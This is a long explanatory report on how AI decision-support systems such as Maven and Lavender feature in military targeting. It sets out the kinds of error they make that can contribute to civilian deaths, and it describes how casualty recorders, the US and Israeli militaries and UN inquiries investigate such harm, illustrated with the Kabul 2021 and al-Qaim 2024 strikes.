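# AI errors that contribute to civilian deaths: the documented cases, how they are investigated, and how often they happen

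## What counts as an AI error that contributes to civilian harm

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to help find, choose and strike targets. The United States does much of this work on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. The system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Israel has used a system called Lavender to score people and another called the Gospel to propose buildings as targets. Some strikes that such systems helped to prepare have killed civilians, but it usually takes an investigation to establish whether a wrong output from the software contributed to the deaths.

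Civilian harm is death or injury to civilians, or damage to civilian objects such as schools, caused by military or official action. Most of the software at issue consists of decision-support systems, which gather data and propose or rank options while a person formally decides. Autonomous weapon systems select and attack targets without further human input once someone activates them. The retired American general David Deptula said in Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the chain of steps leading to a strike and AI that controls it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) explains why this matters for tracing harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system kills no one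 until a person believes the output and acts on it. Some equipment can operate either way. The Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages the target itself.

### The targeting chain

The targeting chain, often called the kill chain, is the sequence from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Armies divide it into different steps. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists six in *What is the kill chain*: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess.

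AI has the most varied uses in finding targets. Computer-vision models scan satellite images and drone video for objects such as vehicles, and Maven marks each detection on the user's screen with a yellow box. Other software transcribes and translates intercepted phone calls. A third kind scores people. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lavender combines patterns of phone calls, messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score, then ranks individuals by it. The Gospel does a comparable job for buildings and infrastructure, using drone footage, intercepts and surveillance data. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

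Fixing a target means establishing its exact position and confirming its status, and tracking it means following its movements. The main tool for both is data fusion, which merges many sources into one picture. The US command for the Middle East fed Maven data from 179 sources in 2024, according to a count cited by CSIS, and the platform shows all of it on a single map. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place.

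At the fourth step, called "target", officers choose the means of attack. A recommendation algorithm in Maven proposes aircraft or other weapons and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, answer questions about documents, summarise them and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Accounts differ on what else they do. Kevin Baker wrote in the essay *Kill Chain* (March 2026) that no language model in Maven detects targets or matches weapons to them. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, July 2026) cites reports that one such model, xAI's Grok, generated 2,000 of roughly 5,000 targets that forces engaged within 96 hours.

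A person then approves the strike, and a weapon engages the target. AI can also help assess the damage afterwards, so the same kind of tool may provide both the reason for an attack and the first account of what it hit.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026) that the chain consists of different algorithms, each building on the output of the last. An uncertain label from the first algorithm can therefore reach the approving officer several layers later with no indication that it was uncertain.

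### Seven ways to be wrong

Stale data is the oldest error on the list and doesn't require machine learning. A record is stale when it was once true but is now false, such as a database entry for a barracks that closed five years ago. It becomes an AI error when a system presents the record as current, alongside information that may be minutes old.

Misclassification is a wrong label for a person or object, such as a civilian car that a model marks as a military vehicle. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. These figures are too old to describe the models of late 2026. The drop in poor conditions is more useful than the exact rates, because wars are also fought in bad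 weather.

Mistranslation is better supported by testimony than most kinds of AI error. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation by Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), quotes an Israeli intelligence officer who had seen targeting mistakes that relied on faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew. The Israeli military says that a person who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations, and that its AI tools make intelligence more accurate. Khlaaf cites a case from the same investigation in which software mistranslated a word for "payment" as "payload" and people were put on a target list, though someone caught the mistake in time. Dialect makes the problem worse, because a model trained on the Arabic of one area can flag a harmless expression from another as suspicious.

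A false association ties a person to a group, a place or another person without good reason. AI for Less Suffering quotes an AP investigation in which an officer described a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic. The spreadsheet was attached to several people's profiles and listed at least 1,000 students' names. It was an exam list, but the targeting system had treated the students as potential fighters.

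Generative models can also hallucinate, producing output that reads as fact but has no support in the input or in the world. OpenAI has acknowledged that its speech model Whisper can make up text that no one said, including violent rhetoric. The AP found that the Israeli military made heavy use of OpenAI models but could not tell which ones. An investigator can use the recording to distinguish a hallucinated sentence from a mistranslated one, because only the mistranslation corresponds to words someone said.

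An AI system can draw a faulty inference from accurate data. Lavender's features offer a plausible example, because frequent changes of address could indicate either a fighter who fears surveillance or a family that has fled bombing.

The last error is an inflated confidence score. Suppose a system marks 1,000 vehicles as military, each with 90 per cent confidence, but only 600 of them are. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are what the system says they are, is 60 per cent. A reviewer who trusts the score expects 100 false alarms but gets 400. An inflated score doesn't create false targets by itself, but reviewers use the score to decide how carefully to check, so it makes all the other errors harder to catch. Human Rights Watch (2026) also warns that the false information AI systems produce is often difficult to detect.

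### One building, four errors

Suppose a militia used a building on the edge of a town as a barracks until eight years ago, when the health ministry took it over as a clinic. The military's facilities database still lists it as a barracks. The fusion software places that entry on a current satellite image, and the clinic enters the queue as an existing military site.

Even with a correct database, any one of three AI errors could make a medical facility look like a military target. A computer-vision model could label the rack of upright oxygen cylinders on a weekly delivery truck a rocket launcher. A scoring system could attribute a fighter's contacts to a night nurse because her phone number was once his, and location data would place "his" phone in the building five nights a week. Machine translation could record a delivery of ammunition when a pharmacist tells a supplier that the doses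 have come, because the local dialect's word for "doses" means "rounds" in the standard language.

In each version, the approving officer gets much the same marker on a map, with a line of justification under it. The evidence of what went wrong is different in each: the date on a database entry, the video frame, the phone company's subscriber records or the original audio. Investigators who ask only whether "the AI" failed would not know which to request.

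The errors can also occur together and seem to confirm one another. Something similar happened in 1999 without AI. *Kill Chain*, drawing on the work of the former navy intelligence officer Jon Lindsay, recounts that CIA analysts had a street address for a Yugoslav procurement agency but no coordinates, so they worked out a position from three outdated maps. NATO aircraft instead hit the Chinese embassy, 440 metres from the intended building, and killed three journalists. The State Department knew the embassy had recently moved there, but the military's facilities database did not show it. Several reviews approved the target because each relied on the one before, which in Lindsay's words "created the illusion of multiple validations".

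### Contributing cause

A contributing cause is a factor without which the harm would probably not have happened as it did, even if other factors were also needed. Suppose an officer approves the strike on the clinic in about a minute, relying on an old database entry that lists it as a barracks, when a web search would have turned up the clinic's opening hours. The strike would not have happened if the database had been current, and it probably would not have happened if the officer had been given another ten minutes and required to search. The outdated entry and the rushed approval are therefore both contributing causes.

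Asking whether the AI or the humans caused the deaths is usually a mistake, because the deaths may have required both. Decision-support systems are designed so that a person accepts the recommendation in every case. In October 2026, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). He may well be right, but that would not rule out a contributing AI error, because a person also makes the final decision when approving a machine's false recommendation.

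The test also excludes some cases in which AI was used. If analysts working by hand would have picked the clinic as a target from the same record and struck it in the same week, the software passed on the error but did not contribute to the harm. If a tool might have caught the mistake but nobody ran it, that counts as a human omission rather than an AI error.

Speed is hard to classify, because software can reproduce its data faithfully and still remove the time in which someone would have noticed a problem. AI for Less Suffering quotes another AP passage, in which an Israeli officer said that checking and clearing one airstrike once occupied as many as 20 people for at least a day. With AI, the military was approving hundreds a week. Baker reports a stated US goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour by 2024. For a cell of 20 soldiers, that is one decision per person every 72 seconds. Whether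 a slower process would have saved a particular building depends on what the reviewers would have done with the time, and that has to be shown for each strike.

### Whether to speak of AI error at all

Much of the argument over responsibility is about this last kind of contribution. The lawyers Woodcock and Dorsey think that asking whether an AI system misidentified a target is too narrow, because it treats the software as a separate source of mistakes. They see the software as one part of a larger targeting system of databases, interfaces, staff and deadlines. In their view, AI can do damage without creating faulty intelligence, because it turns existing mistakes into strike options very quickly and reduces the opportunities for the checks that the law of war requires. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, weakens the remaining checks.

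Others think the phrase "AI error" mostly helps the people in charge. Baker argues that it presents a strike as a technical fault that a better algorithm could have prevented, and hides people's decisions to compress the kill chain and treat deliberation as delay. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, also blames the decision process. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Former officials and others who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* went further, blaming the human analysts who compile target lists and saying that AI might have caught the mistake at Minab.

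The first two positions are closer than they sound. Crootof writes that AI magnifies old sources of error and creates new ones, and Baker's complaint about compressed time is nearly the same as Woodcock and Dorsey's. The main disagreement is with anyone who treats a human failing as proof that the software played no part. The embassy bombing shows that outdated data can lead to civilian deaths without AI, but not that AI has no effect on how many such deaths occur. Identifying a technical error need not excuse anyone, because each kind traces back to the people who let the database go out of date, set the threshold for a score or fixed the pace of approvals. Khlaaf thinks the technology is unreliable and also says, without contradiction, that militaries use it to "launder accountability".

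### Four grades of evidence

These criteria can be applied to a real strike only if we know what part AI played in it, and the evidence for that varies widely. This report uses four grades for AI's role: confirmed by the operator, reported by people with direct knowledge, inferred from circumstances, and only alleged.

The weakest evidence that AI contributed to a strike is official silence. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* (2026) notes that no one will say whether Maven was involved in the Minab strike and adds that this "pretty much tells you right there that it was", but officials in this field refuse to discuss most things. Inference from known facts is stronger but still inconclusive. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the timing of deaths with the introduction of Maven. A rise at that moment is a reason to investigate,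 but a heavier bombing campaign could produce the same pattern. Direct knowledge is much stronger evidence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on Minab citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who listed overreliance on AI among several contributing failures.

The wording of a source doesn't show how strong its evidence is. *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, states without qualification that Maven's recommendations "contributed to" the attack on the school. The monitor labels that summary as AI-generated and bases it on press coverage, so it can be no more reliable than the articles it summarizes.

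An operator may confirm that it used AI in a campaign without confirming that it used AI in a particular strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials have said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran. That earns the highest grade for the campaign, but not for any single strike in it. In February 2024, a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An American official said at the time, "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats" (quoted in Newswav's copy of *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*). The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi and sent his family condolences. When Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, and The Independent connected the two statements, a spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether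 it had used AI in specific strikes. AI's role is therefore confirmed for that wave of strikes but only inferred for the one that killed al-Rawi.

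## Establishing that civilians were harmed, and by whom

Before anyone can look for a fault in the software, somebody has to show that people died or lost a building, that they were civilians, and that a particular force was responsible. Inquiries usually follow this order. For example, the US military had already accepted that it killed al-Rawi when Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had helped to pick the target. Any of these facts can be hard to prove. Investigators can't tell from rubble who was in a house, a hospital's list of the dead may not separate fighters from civilians, and where several air forces fly over the same city, each can blame the others.

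Casualty recorders, mostly small non-governmental groups working from public sources, tend to be the first to document civilian harm. The military that carried out the strike has flight logs and video that these groups lack, and it decides for itself whether to accept a claim. UN commissions of inquiry, if they are set up at all, come later and look mainly for violations of law.

### From a local report to a graded claim

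Researchers at Airwars read local-language news and social media every day for allegations that a strike harmed civilians. For each allegation, they search for everything else published about the event, such as posts by residents' groups, pages honouring the dead, video from the scene and reports by other organisations. They keep digital copies of it all. Airwars' *Casualty Recording* gives a running total of 192,885 preserved items and 12,550 incidents across 12 conflicts.

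Airwars' *Source Library Explanatory Note* (2026) calls an incident at this stage "researched". It has a date, a rough location and a folder of sources, but no agreed casualty count or named culprit. A second team then reads the whole folder, writes an account of the strike, settles on a range for the number of dead and injured, and records how far the sources agree on who was responsible. Every entry goes through at least three rounds of review before it enters the public archive.

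Airwars' *Methodology* defines two grades for each published entry, one of which concerns the harm. A "fair" claim has two or more credible sources and a likely or confirmed military action nearby on that date, while a "weak" claim has a single source. Airwars marks a claim "contested" if sources disagree about what happened or who did it, and "discounted" if the evidence shows that the dead were combatants or that someone else was probably responsible. The top grade, "confirmed", requires a belligerent to accept responsibility. Even a strike with fifty witnesses and clear video stays at "fair" until a belligerent does so, which means the share of confirmed cases depends on militaries' willingness to admit harm as well as on the strength of the evidence.

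The other grade concerns attribution. A strike is "declared" if the attacker has acknowledged it and "likely" if at least two sources name the same attacker. Weapon remnants can help identify the attacker, because a tail fin or a data plate may come from a munition that only one side uses. They help less when allies use the same bombs, as the United States and Israel do.

Airwars calls a location exact only when it can match images of the strike to features on a satellite picture. A report that names a particular school doesn't qualify, because the missile may have landed next door. This accuracy matters to an inquiry into AI because an investigator who has the wrong building will ask for the wrong target file.

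Recording victims' names helps investigators avoid counting the same person twice and lets others check the count. In Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, one record of an Israeli strike names 63 victims and matches 29 of the names to identity numbers held by the Gaza health ministry. This work can take more than a year. Airwars published its record of the 31 October 2023 strike on the Jabalia refugee camp the next day and was still updating it in March 2025. According to that record, the strike killed at least 126 civilians, 68 of them children.

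Official strike data are often too vague to match against such a record. The US-led coalition against ISIS counted anything from one bomb on one vehicle to dozens of bombs on a compound as a single strike, and it generally gave the largest town in the province as the location. Someone whose house collapsed in a village 30 kilometres from that town could not tell from the daily releases whether the coalition had bombed the village.

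Groups that record civilian harm also have to keep up with the pace of bombing. In the first weeks of the 2026 war in Iran, from 28 February to 23 March, Human Rights Activists in Iran recorded at least 1,443 civilian deaths from American and Israeli airstrikes, including at least 217 children. A joint brief published by the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC, 2026) describes those figures as verified minimums. Airwars documented at least 130 incidents over the same weeks, and by June it had tracked 1,000 across 14 countries.

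### The American procedure

The Department of Defense instruction *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) sets out the US military's rules for every operation in which it uses force, including secret ones. Each major command is supposed to have a civilian harm assessment cell, a small staff with expertise in intelligence, weapons and the local language. The cell collects reports from the military's own units, other government agencies, allies, journalists, NGOs and members of the public. To take a report further, it needs a date, a time, a specific place and some indication that American forces may have caused harm. The cell is supposed to ask the source for any of these details that are missing.

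In the initial review, staff compare the report with other reports to catch duplicates, and with the command's record of its own operations to look for a match. The instruction requires them to search a wide enough area and period, which matters because a survivor may misremember the hour or name the nearest large village. It sets no separate standard of proof for this review. If the reviewers can't identify any American operation that might have caused the harm, they may recommend that the command stop there, so a true claim can fail because someone logged the strike at the wrong coordinates.

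If the review finds a possible match, the cell or another unit carries out a civilian harm assessment to decide whether American operations "more likely than not" harmed civilians. Under the instruction, the standard is met if there is reason to believe that civilians were killed or injured and the other available information doesn't give greater reason to believe they weren't. Read literally, this definition requires only evenly balanced evidence. Staff don't need to examine any imagery to find that civilians were harmed, and they can give a range if they can't settle on a number of casualties.

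Nobody directly involved in the strike may take part in the assessment, although a commander or a person the commander designates approves the result. If new information could change the outcome, the command must reopen the case or begin an investigation. The rules are weaker for damage to buildings than for deaths and injuries, because each commander decides which kinds of damage require an assessment.

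Commanders may order a command investigation, the formal stage, when an assessment leaves questions open, when they suspect misconduct, or when the case is complex. They may also skip the assessment. Investigations follow each service's own rules. The Army's Regulation 15-6 requires more evidence for a finding than against it. That threshold is about the same as in an assessment, but the investigating officer can take sworn statements and make findings about individuals. If credible information indicates that a crime caused the harm, staff must suspend their assessment, preserve the evidence and call in military criminal investigators. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

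Commands must record certain facts about every case, including the date, the place, the munition, the units and aircraft, and whether they planned the strike in advance or launched it at short notice. They don't have to record what software they used, so a command could follow the rules without noting whether an AI system had proposed the target.

### Different tests for different questions

UN commissions of inquiry and fact-finding missions generally ask whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that an event happened. A commission meets this test when it has enough reliable and consistent information for an ordinarily prudent person to conclude that it happened as described. Lawyers usually rank the test somewhat below "more likely than not" and far below the criminal standard.

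A UN commission applies a lower standard of proof than an American assessment, but its findings are no less serious. An American assessment determines only whether US operations harmed civilians, and under the instruction a positive result does not in itself indicate a violation of the law of war. A UN commission can conclude on "reasonable grounds" that a state committed a war crime, usually without access to the attacker's logs or video. Its report can justify a criminal investigation but cannot convict anyone.

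Israel's system is designed from the start to identify possible crimes. In 2014 the military set up the General Staff Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism, which establishes the facts of what it calls exceptional incidents and passes them to military prosecutors. The prosecutors open a criminal investigation if they find reasonable suspicion of criminal misconduct. This threshold is modest, but the military holds that a civilian's death alone seldom meets it. According to the IDF's *Addressing Alleged Misconduct in the Context of the War in Gaza* (2024), most such deaths can be explained as a "reasonable aftermath of lawful operational activity".

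Two decisions announced in August 2026 show that an official inquiry can establish civilian deaths and a serious mistake without leading to criminal charges. The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents Examined by the General Staff Fact-Finding* (2026) covers the April 2024 strike that killed seven employees of the charity World Central Kitchen. Soldiers had seen a gunman on an aid truck and concluded that Hamas had taken over the convoy. They later mistook several other people for armed men and struck the cars those people got into. The military dismissed two officers from their posts and reprimanded three commanders. Prosecutors acknowledged "serious failures" but found no reasonable suspicion of a crime.

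The other case involved stale data, with no reported role for AI. In February 2024, troops in Khan Yunis fired a shell at a window of a dark building overlooking their route, killing two women. The building belonged to Médecins Sans Frontières. The military had more recent information linking the building to the charity, but the troops didn't have it, and they couldn't see the sign on the front because they were approaching from behind. Prosecutors again declined to open a criminal investigation, but they told commanders to consider disciplinary measures.

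### How often a claim leads to a finding

A complete American acceptance rate would require a list of every claim and its outcome. The available figures only allow a comparison between the deaths the military admits and those outsiders count. In October 2020, Airwars reported that American operations in Yemen had probably killed at least 86 civilians during Donald Trump's first presidency, while the military admitted to no more than a dozen, or at most 14 per cent of that number. Weak claims may explain part of the gap, but a sevenfold difference is hard to explain by caution alone, especially as Airwars gave its figure as a minimum. Britain had a worse record, admitting to killing one civilian in eight years of war against ISIS. Airwars and the Guardian then found evidence of at least six probable British strikes that had harmed civilians in Mosul alone.

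More is known about the Israeli mechanism, largely because the Israeli human rights group Yesh Din has followed it for years. A Yesh Din staff member reports in +972 Magazine's *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended* that the mechanism received reports of 664 incidents from Gaza in nearly a decade before October 2023. Of these, 41 (about 6 per cent) led to criminal investigations, and one led to a conviction. The convicted man, a tank commander who had authorised the shooting of a farmer, received 30 days of military work.

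The backlog has since grown. Between October 2023 and the end of July 2024, the military referred at least 1,456 incidents to the mechanism. Its guidelines set an initial timeframe of 30 days for a review, but by August 2026 it had finished about 150. Prosecutors are known to have sent four of those for criminal investigation. Military police have opened at least 72 other investigations without going through the mechanism, a route more common for looting and the abuse of detainees than for airstrikes. Drop Site News' *There Have Only Been 3 Criminal Indictments Against Israeli Soldiers for Gaza* used the military's replies to freedom of information requests to count three indictments for all Gaza-related offences in the first 18 months of the war.

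Press reports often cite a higher-sounding figure from the British monitoring group Action on Armed Violence, which examined 52 cases from October 2023 to June 2025 that together involved 1,303 Palestinian deaths. According to The Independent's *88% of Israeli war crimes investigations end without charges, watchdog says*, Israel had closed 88 per cent of the cases without charges or a finding of wrongdoing. Firstpost's *Nearly 90% of Israeli war crime investigations closed or unresolved* (2025) says the figure covers both closed and unresolved cases, and lists the killing of at least 112 people in a queue in February 2024 as unresolved. Firstpost's description must be the right one if the 88 per cent includes that case. An open case may still end in charges, so the 88 per cent is better understood as the share with no adverse finding so far. The sample also consists of incidents that the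 military acknowledged or the international press covered, which are the most likely to receive attention.

These percentages are not directly comparable to the American ones. The Israeli figures measure how often prosecutors suspect a crime, so the World Central Kitchen strike counts as a case without criminal proceedings, even though the military admits that it killed seven aid workers by mistake. In the American system, the same admission would count as an accepted claim.

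The Netherlands has moved towards publishing more of its findings. In 2015 its aircraft bombed an ISIS bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians, but the Dutch government did not publicly acknowledge its role until 2019. In March 2025 the defence ministry released the results of its largest assessment yet of civilian harm claims from the war against ISIS, which Airwars called unprecedented transparency. Publishing the results is useful even when claims are rejected, because families and casualty recorders can see which ones were rejected and send new evidence. The American instruction requires commands to publish results at least quarterly and briefly explain each rejection, with exceptions for secrecy and suspected disinformation.

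Evidence from outside the military can also overturn an official account. After Israeli troops killed 15 people, including paramedics, in southern Gaza in March 2025, the military said the vehicles had approached without headlights or emergency signals. It backed away from that account when phone footage showed the vehicles driving slowly with their lights flashing (Frankel and Magdy, 2026, *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab*). Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation 17 months after the killings.

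### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

American officials confidently denied that a drone strike in Kabul had harmed civilians, then admitted less than three weeks later that it had. Nobody has reported that AI played a part in the strike, so it is a useful baseline for cases that involve AI.

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans outside Kabul airport. The US military expected another attack and had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla. Three days later, drone crews found such a car and followed it for about eight hours. They saw the driver stop at a building they took for an Islamic State safe house, and watched men load the car with heavy containers they took for explosives. When the car reached a courtyard in a residential area, a crew fired a Hellfire missile at it.

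The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for the American aid organisation Nutrition and Education International. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, as InterAction's *Defense Department Releases First-Ever Policy on Civilian Harm Mitigation* records. Seven of the dead were children.

Officials said at first that the strike had prevented an imminent attack. They cited a large secondary explosion as proof that the car had carried a bomb, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike". On 10 September, The New York Times published a reconstruction based on security-camera footage from the aid organisation, interviews with Ahmadi's colleagues and relatives, and images of the courtyard. The suspicious building was the organisation's office, and the footage showed Ahmadi filling containers with water to take home. Weapons experts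 who studied the scene saw damage consistent with one missile and no sign of a second large blast. A week later, the military admitted that it had killed ten civilians.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that he had found no violation of law, including the law of war. He attributed the mistake to errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new observations as support for existing beliefs. The drone video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but Said thought an observer could easily have missed the child in real time.

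In Kabul, people who had watched live video for most of a working day mistook water for explosives and linked Ahmadi to a safe house because he stopped at his own office. If software had made these errors, we would call the first a misclassification and the second a false association. So when investigators find one of these errors in an AI-assisted strike, they still have to show whether the software or an analyst made it. They may also lack the access that journalists had in Kabul, who could walk into the courtyard, talk to the family and collect footage from the office.

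### The cuts to American civilian-harm offices

The Kabul strike helped bring about the American procedure described above. InterAction, an alliance of aid organisations, says the reforms gained new urgency from that strike and from a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, which the military covered up. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered an action plan in January 2022, and the version released that August contained 133 actions. It created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support commands and study past mistakes. It also provided for a shared database of civilian harm reports and for red teams, which test other explanations of what analysts think they are seeing.

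By February 2025 the department had mostly completed more than half of the plan's 11 objectives, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026). That month the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating the center or cutting it sharply. The Army also wanted to abolish both the action plan and the 2023 instruction. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the center, and its June budget estimates cut the program's funding and staff positions.

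By April 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth had still not announced a decision on the proposals, but much of the system had stopped working. The steering committee had not met since December 2024. One command had got rid of most of its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025. The Army stopped funding red team instructors and the database, which had passed three of its five development milestones and was due to enter use on 1 October 2025.

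In a report dated 13 May 2026, the inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, a policy that federal law requires. The report found that the department does not have all the staff and capabilities it needs to comply fully. Besides the cuts, the inspector general cited slow hiring, which had held the plan back for years, and a steering committee that did not assign responsibility for particular actions until December 2024.

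The Pentagon's Under Secretary for Policy disputed the legal point, answering that the department had complied by naming a senior official for civilian casualties and that the center still had full-time staff. He refused to draw up a plan for compliance. The inspector general replied that the law also requires the official to oversee how the department reviews claims, records data and identifies causes, and left the recommendation unresolved. Appointing someone to supervise this work is weak compliance if the people who would do it have left.

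Critics thought the report was too mild. The former chief of harm assessments at the center told The Intercept (2026) the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage. At a House hearing on 15 May, lawmakers accused the Pentagon of gutting a program that Congress had mandated (Army Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, 2026). In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democrats wrote to Hegseth that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to meet its legal duties, according to a later Intercept article (2026).

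An earlier study for the Pentagon, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, warned that officials sometimes treat accounting for harm as secondary to preventing it, although assessments are one of the ways a military learns what to prevent. On the day the inspector general's report came out, the American commander overseeing the war in Iran said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept noted that the database the Army had stopped funding could have served that purpose.

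## Finding out whether AI was part of the decision

A military can admit that it killed a civilian without saying anything about the software its planners used, and outsiders rarely learn much more, partly because of secrecy. The United States deployed Project Maven's algorithms in the war in Iraq and Syria in December 2017, but the number of American strikes they assisted there remains classified, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026).

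A bigger problem is that the people who assess civilian harm don't usually ask whether AI was involved. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that none of the hundreds of American assessments its researchers have read, including those the Pentagon released to The New York Times in 2022, explored the technology behind the choice of target. An investigator with the right clearance can read a secret log, but clearance doesn't help if no log was kept.

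Officials also tend to disclose the use of AI late, and they are most willing to talk about it when they think a strike has gone well. In the al-Rawi case, the official made the statement about AI ten months before the military accepted that the strikes had killed civilians.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

The best evidence is the system's log of what the software displayed, to whom and when. A log doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and it can show whether AI had a part in a strike. But it can't prove that an officer looked at a marker on the screen. The military holds the logs, and none is public for either of the two strikes described below.

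Official statements usually confirm that AI was used in a campaign rather than in a particular strike, as do the statements on Iran that Klare reports. There is little reason to doubt these confirmations, because officials give up some secrecy to make them. Denials need closer reading, because "no indication that AI was used" may mean either that someone checked the logs and found nothing or that nobody checked.

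Insiders can describe what happened on a particular night, which officials seldom do. But they may have reasons to shape the story, since a developer tends to recall the software's successes and a disillusioned analyst its failures. Much of their testimony is also about routine. The Israeli intelligence officers who talked to reporters about Lavender, for example, explained how their units generally worked, which is good evidence of a practice but doesn't establish how any one family died.

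Reporters writing a book have more time to persuade reluctant sources to talk. Manson spent almost a year trying to persuade Drew Cukor, a retired Marine, according to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from the 2026 book *Project Maven*. But the information reaches the public later, and readers can't check an interview as they could check a document. Articles that repeat a book's account add no evidence for it.

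Procurement and deployment records show that a unit could have used a system, but not whether it did. Maven was running at more than 60 sites in 2018, according to a review of Manson's book in Lawfare. Yet one group of special operators had earlier found the software so useless that they disconnected it, and Manson writes that it "may as well have been in a closet".

Deployment dates have the same weakness. In August 2026 the Pentagon accepted that an American ground operation with air support in the Iraqi town of Al Baghdadi had killed eight civilians in January 2018. Maven had arrived in the theatre the month before. This makes Maven's involvement possible, and nothing more. Dates are more useful for ruling AI out, although Shabibi notes that recent research has moved the first use of many systems back by years. (The same dates underlie Shabibi's comparison of strike data from Somalia.)

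Lawsuits can force a military to release internal documents written before it had a public account to defend. National Public Radio (NPR) sued the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act for its records on Barisha and obtained a redacted copy of a secret report. But a court can only order the release of what someone wrote down. The report contained a good deal about warning shots, but NPR's 2023 article on it doesn't mention Maven.

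### The al-Qaim strike, February 2024

On 28 January 2024, a drone attack on an American base in Jordan killed three US service members. The United States responded on the night of 2 February by striking more than 85 targets at seven facilities in Iraq and Syria, which it linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and allied militias. Its aircraft used more than 125 precision munitions in about half an hour.

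Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a construction diploma student, lived on a quiet street in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. He heard noise overhead and stepped outside, where a missile destroyed a parked car a few metres away and killed him. His brother Anmar, a nurse at the local hospital, had to identify the remains rescuers found by flashlight. The family needed two days to gather the rest.

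Most local sources called al-Rawi a civilian, but one Facebook post listed him among the dead of a militia brigade, so Airwars counted him only in its maximum estimate.

Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg News that machine-learning algorithms had helped to narrow down the targets for the strikes of 2 February (*US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*). By Moore's account, Maven helped to find possible targets but did not verify them or direct weapons at them, and a person checked the result of every AI step. Central Command had also tried out software that recommended weapons and the order of attack, but in exercises in late 2023 it "frequently fell short" of humans. Moore thought the AI's mistakes tended to be "pretty obvious", but less obvious ones could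 still go unnoticed.

The military was slower to deal with the death. On 21 May 2024, more than three months after the strike, CJTF-OIR (2024), the American-led task force against ISIS, still listed the case as under review. Its first admission came on 31 December, when its *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024) stated that a US strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. The entry covered both al-Qaim in Iraq and al-Mayadeen in Syria, and Airwars pointed out that it didn't identify the country where they had died.

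The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) then gave a different count, one adult man killed in al-Qaim. The unit involved had not interviewed witnesses or visited the site. It relied on intelligence reports, imagery, public sources and information from the Iraqi foreign ministry, and it noted that airborne sensors had a clear view of the strike in good weather. The entry does not mention AI or name the intended target.

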